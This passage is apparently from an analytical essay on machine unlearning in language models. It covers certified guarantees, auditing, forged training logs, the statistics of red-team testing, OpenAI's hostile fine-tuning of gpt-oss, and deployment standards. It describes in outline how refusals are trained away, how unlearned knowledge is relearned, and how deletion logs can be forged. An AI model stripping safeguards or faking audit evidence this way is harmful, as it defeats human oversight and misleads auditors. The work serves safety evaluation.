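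Giving approved users the base model, as Li and colleagues proposed, would spare many professionals these drawbacks but create new ones. A student or a small clinic may not qualify for approval, and the company has to keep a second, more dangerous model secure. Whether unlearning is worthwhile depends on how much the base model would help an attacker. If it helps as little as the models in the 2025 trial seemed to, even modest damage to vaccine research could outweigh the benefit of unlearning. A company could reasonably accept much greater damage if the base model made a novice several times more likely to succeed.

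## What evidence is enough for which claim

A company that uses unlearning still needs evidence for what it tells customers and regulators about the result. It could offer a mathematical guarantee, a record of how it changed the model, or the results of failed attacks. These support different claims, and the company needs far more evidence if it publishes the weights than if it only lets users prompt the model.

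### Mathematical guarantees

The definition of approximate unlearning compares $U$, the model that unlearning produces, with $R$, a model trained without the forget set. Applied to an attack $A$ that tries to extract a deleted record, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning means

$$P[A \text{ succeeds on } U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A \text{ succeeds on } R] + \delta ,$$

and the same with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. In words, no attack does much better on the unlearned model than on one that never saw the record. Suppose an attacker can guess a patient's diagnosis from $R$ 2 per cent of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the attacker can do so from $U$ at most about 2.2 per cent of the time. This limit also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet, and to people who hold the weights and retrain them. It doesn't apply to someone who kept a copy of the base model.

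*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) points out that most methods with such a guarantee need a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. The developer can calculate how far deleting a few records moves the bottom of the bowl, and can hide the difference by adding enough random noise to the weights. But a neural network's loss has many valleys, and a small change in the data can send training into a different one. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a key barrier to certified unlearning in deep models.

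A few methods do work without convexity. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) returns the model to an earlier stage of training, continues without the deleted records and then adds noise. To forget $m$ of $n$ records, the noise needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\, h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{L\,n\,\varepsilon} .$$

Here $G$ limits the size of the gradients, $L$ limits how abruptly they change, and $h(K)$ shrinks as the number of unlearning steps $K$ grows. Because $m$ is in the numerator, forgetting 1,000 records out of 10,000 takes at least 1,000 times as much noise as forgetting one, for the same number of steps. The required noise is tolerable for one person's data but not for a subject spread over a large part of the training set.

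*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) objects that some earlier methods set the noise using a constant like $L$, which is hard to compute for a modern network. Its own method avoids the constant by limiting the size of the weights and adding noise while fine-tuning the model on the retain set. This resembles UNDO's sequence of damage and repair, but comes with a proof. As with UNDO, the repair would probably take a lot of compute for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck still list formal guarantees among the open problems for language models.

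Even a perfect guarantee would be weak evidence that a dangerous capability is gone, because it would only show that $U$ matches $R$, and $R$ may be able to infer the hazardous steps.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also developed a way to refute a claimed value of $\varepsilon$. They train a model on a randomly chosen half of a pool of data batches, then unlearn that half. An auditor uses the resulting model to guess which batches it was trained on. After many runs, the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. On a set of small images and on text by Shakespeare, the lower bounds were very small for methods with a proof, but often above 50 or 60 for gradient ascent and other heuristic methods. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ that large would rule out practically nothing.

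A small lower bound doesn't confirm a guarantee, because a better auditor might guess more batches correctly. The test also requires training and unlearning the model many times, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

### Records of the procedure

Someone who asks a company to delete her data may want proof that it did so. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the final weights can't provide this proof, because training on different data can lead to practically the same weights. The paper also shows how a dishonest company could fake a training log offered as proof.

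Each training step uses a minibatch of $b$ examples and changes the weights by their average gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(w_t, x_i) .$$

In what Thudi and colleagues call forging, a company keeps its old weights and changes the training log. For every step that used the deleted record, it looks for a minibatch that lacks the record but has almost the same average gradient, and logs that one instead. An inspector who repeats the step gets the logged weights to within a small error and approves.

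They tried it on single training steps of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew minibatches of 1,000 images at random, kept the best, and reproduced the original steps with an error of about $10^{-6}$. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

These errors are small partly because one image in a minibatch of 1,000 has little effect. At the learning rate of 0.01, its contribution to a step is its gradient multiplied by 0.00001, so leaving it out would also have changed little. Forging wouldn't necessarily save work here. One pass through the data takes only 60 steps, so a company that had to try more than 60 minibatches per forged step would do less work by retraining. With more data, forging could save much more.

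Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reply in *The Measure of Deception* that suitable replacement data are extremely rare. If a data point has $d$ values and the replacement's gradient must match to within $\epsilon$, they show under certain assumptions that the volume of suitable points shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r < d$ depends on the model. With $d - r = 20$, a tolerance ten times tighter makes this bound ten billion times smaller. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. They also cite two earlier counterarguments, that rounding errors make exact forging unrealistic and that forged minibatches usually cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training.

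This makes a log harder to fake than Thudi and colleagues suggested, but the log still isn't proof. Their forger used genuine images from the same dataset, so an inspector who checked each image individually would find nothing odd.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran, and only if outsiders can verify that claim. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes this approach. It uses a cryptographic proof to show that the company performed the stated computation, without revealing the data, and adds defences against two kinds of forging. Such a proof would be good evidence that a company retrained without somebody's medical record. But if the company ran RMU, the proof would show only that it ran RMU correctly.

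The argument about forging therefore has little bearing on claims about hazardous knowledge, for which testers have to attack the finished model.

### What a failed attack supports

Suppose testers draw 300 attack prompts at random from a large collection, and none of them works. If each had a chance $p$ of working, the chance of 300 failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$:

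$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

If $n$ attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that fewer than one attack in a million works would take about three million attacks with no successes.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge recognises every success. If the 300 prompts were ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all wordings of an idea worked or failed together, there would be only ten independent trials and the bound would be 26 per cent. If the judge recognised only 80 per cent of successes, the bound for 300 independent prompts would rise from 1 to about 1.25 per cent.

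A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the average attack in the collection, whereas a safety claim must cover the best attack that the attacker's access and budget allow. If one of 1,000 strategies always works and the others never do, 300 random draws will miss it 74 per cent of the time. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies may find it, and will then succeed every time.

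For adaptive attackers, the independent unit is a whole campaign rather than a single prompt. If two expert teams each attack a model for a month and fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the share of similar teams that would succeed. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 teams, more than any company will hire, so the evidence must instead come from how well the teams search. One way to check this is to hide a known weakness in a copy of the model and see whether the teams find it, much as Deeb and Roger tried their relearning test on a model with hidden facts.

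### What official documents ask for

Official and expert documents give more guidance on how developers should test open-weight models than on what counts as successful unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a key gap in the evidence on whether technical safeguards prevent misuse of such models in the real world. It notes that developers have started to use these safeguards, but that their robustness is still hard to measure reliably.

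*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside testers attacked them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody has yet thoroughly compared the different types of method. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts a safeguard in a published model as robust only if it survives hostile fine-tuning.

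The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is broader. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting for models that pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must consider mitigations such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered users of a hosted service. Phased access fits the evidence on unlearning well because a company can learn from attacks on a hosted model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

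Shankar and colleagues describe how OpenAI introduced ways for users to request erasure of their personal data after Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023. A way to request erasure is not evidence that a model has forgotten anything, and a company that receives such a request still needs a record of what it did.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The most detailed company example comes from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried, before the release, to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

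They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it further to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including those in WMDP. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

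OpenAI's threshold was its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already judged its model o3 to be below that level. After the hostile training, gpt-oss slightly beat o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

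This test had a far larger budget than the published attacks on unlearned models. It also avoids the problem of information injection, because it measures how capable an attacker could make the model, not whether the model already had the knowledge.

Gpt-oss had not undergone unlearning, but its developers had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that the halving lowered its biology scores, since o4-mini, a similar model trained without that change, did about as well. The case for release therefore depended mainly on the model's limited abilities.

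Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the documents the filter had removed. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what people could already download. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level, so a developer also needs a fixed threshold.

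### One unlearned model in three deployments

Suppose a company has unlearned hazardous virology from a model, which now scores near chance on the WMDP benchmark. The evidence the company needs depends on who can use the model and what they can do with it. Shankar and colleagues match threats to three depths of forgetting. They consider suppressing outputs enough against people who try to extract copyrighted text with prompts. For memorised personal data, they also require weaker traces inside the model. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting, which means the model is equivalent to one trained only on the retained data.

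They set the same requirement for hazardous knowledge however the model is deployed. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a defence is only as strong as the attackers it has faced, and that suppression can stop casual attackers who only have prompts. They also class relearning as an attack by people who know only the model's design, although it requires the weights or fine-tuning access. The attacker's access is therefore the better starting point for setting requirements. In the table, "inferred" marks requirements that follow from the experiments but no source states as a rule.

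| Deployment | Minimum requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Adaptive attacks by testers who know the unlearning method | Shankar and colleagues |
| Hosted service | Fine-tuning attacks, to estimate what future prompts might recover | Che and colleagues |
| Hosted service | Tests of the complete service, including its search and software tools | Inferred |
| Hosted service | Limits on queries, and a test budget at least as large | Inferred |
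| Hosted fine-tuning | A new round of unlearning after each customer's training | Li and colleagues |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Attacks with harmless and hostile data, up to the largest amount on sale | Inferred |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A test of every customer's finished model | Inferred |
| Open weights | Hostile fine-tuning by experts with a budget of at least a million dollars | Wallace and colleagues |
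| Open weights | Comparison with a danger threshold and with models already available | Wallace and colleagues |
| Open weights | The same attack on a model trained on filtered data | Inferred |
| Open weights | Tests after compression and pruning, and with hazardous documents in the prompt | Inferred |

For a hosted service, the company can estimate from its own controls how many prompts an attacker could send, and each team of testers should have at least that many. For example, if monitoring closes an account after 500 suspicious prompts and an attacker could plausibly open 20 accounts, each team should have at least 10,000 prompts. The company could then say: "Two outside teams that knew our unlearning method each sent 10,000 prompts to the complete service. Neither obtained virology help that our reviewers rated above the threshold. We will repeat the test whenever we change the model,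 its filters or its tools."

If prompting fails to recover the knowledge but fine-tuning quickly restores it, the company can still make this claim. It should then guard the weights as carefully as those of the base model, because a thief could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

**A company that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service** has to repeat the unlearning and the tests after each customer's training. Its trial attacks should include fine-tuning on harmless data in the same form as the forgotten material. If a customer can run several jobs in a row, the company has to limit the total size of an account's jobs, not just the size of each one.

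If a filtered model becomes just as capable after the same training, the company needs a lower limit or stricter screening of the data. Checking every model also matters. If 20 out of 1,000 customers restore the knowledge and the final check misses 5 per cent of such cases, one dangerous model gets through on average.

A company might claim, "We unlearn virology again after each customer trains a model, and we test every model before it goes into use. In trials with up to five million tokens of harmless or hostile data, the most one account can use, no model exceeded the threshold." Little published evidence yet supports this arrangement, so the company would have to produce most of the evidence itself.

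Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't limit what people do with them, so the testing budget has to reflect the resources of a capable attacker. The number of retries should depend on the hazard. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of their professional-level hacking exercises. They note that someone searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

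The company should attack the base model in the same way. If the base model also stays below the threshold, the release doesn't depend on unlearning, much as with gpt-oss. If the base model exceeds the threshold, unlearning has to keep the released model below it, and a method that withstands only a few hundred steps can't do that against this attacker. Training a new model on filtered data would be a better basis for release, though that model would need the same tests.

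The company could defensibly say that experts spent two million dollars trying to make this model dangerous and did not bring it above the threshold, but that more money, better data or later methods might. It shouldn't say it has removed the knowledge unless the unlearned model also relearns about as slowly as the filtered one.

### Removal or suppression as the standard

Shankar and colleagues argue that removal should be the standard for hazardous knowledge. They compare current benchmarks to a security test that checks whether a door is locked but never tries to pick the lock. Their argument is strongest for published weights, because nobody can take the weights back and attackers can work on them for years with methods that didn't exist at release. Better extraction methods won't recover knowledge that the model no longer contains.

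Others accept suppression if the developer states which attacks it withstands. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, provide an example of such a method. They train a classifier to tell hazardous activations from harmless ones, then change the model so that hazardous text produces activations that the classifier labels harmless. They also look for weights $\theta$ at which the forgetting loss $\ell_f$ stays low after any small change $\delta$:

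$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) .$$

This would protect against every change to the weights up to size $\rho$ if the training found the true maximum and brought the loss low enough. These methods only estimate the maximum, and an attacker with the weights can make changes larger than $\rho$. Yan and colleagues report better resistance than earlier methods to particular jailbreaks and relearning attacks, which is useful for a hosted service even if the model still has the knowledge.

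Nobody can prove that unlearning has removed knowledge from a large model, so testers have to infer removal from failed attacks and from comparison with models that never learned the material. Even removal may not be enough, because prompts can reintroduce the knowledge to a model that learns well from context, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes. A regulator who insisted on proof of removal would have to reject every unlearned model, including hosted ones for which suppression makes attacks harder.

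The other standard lets a developer choose a threat model that its product will withstand, such as an attacker limited to 16 training steps. Someone else should therefore set the attacker's access and budget, based on how the developer will deploy the model. For a hosted service, suppression is then a reasonable standard, because the developer can withdraw or repair the model when somebody finds a new attack. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, so it should have to show either that the unlearned model is no easier to make dangerous than one that never learned the material, or that even the base model would be safe to release.
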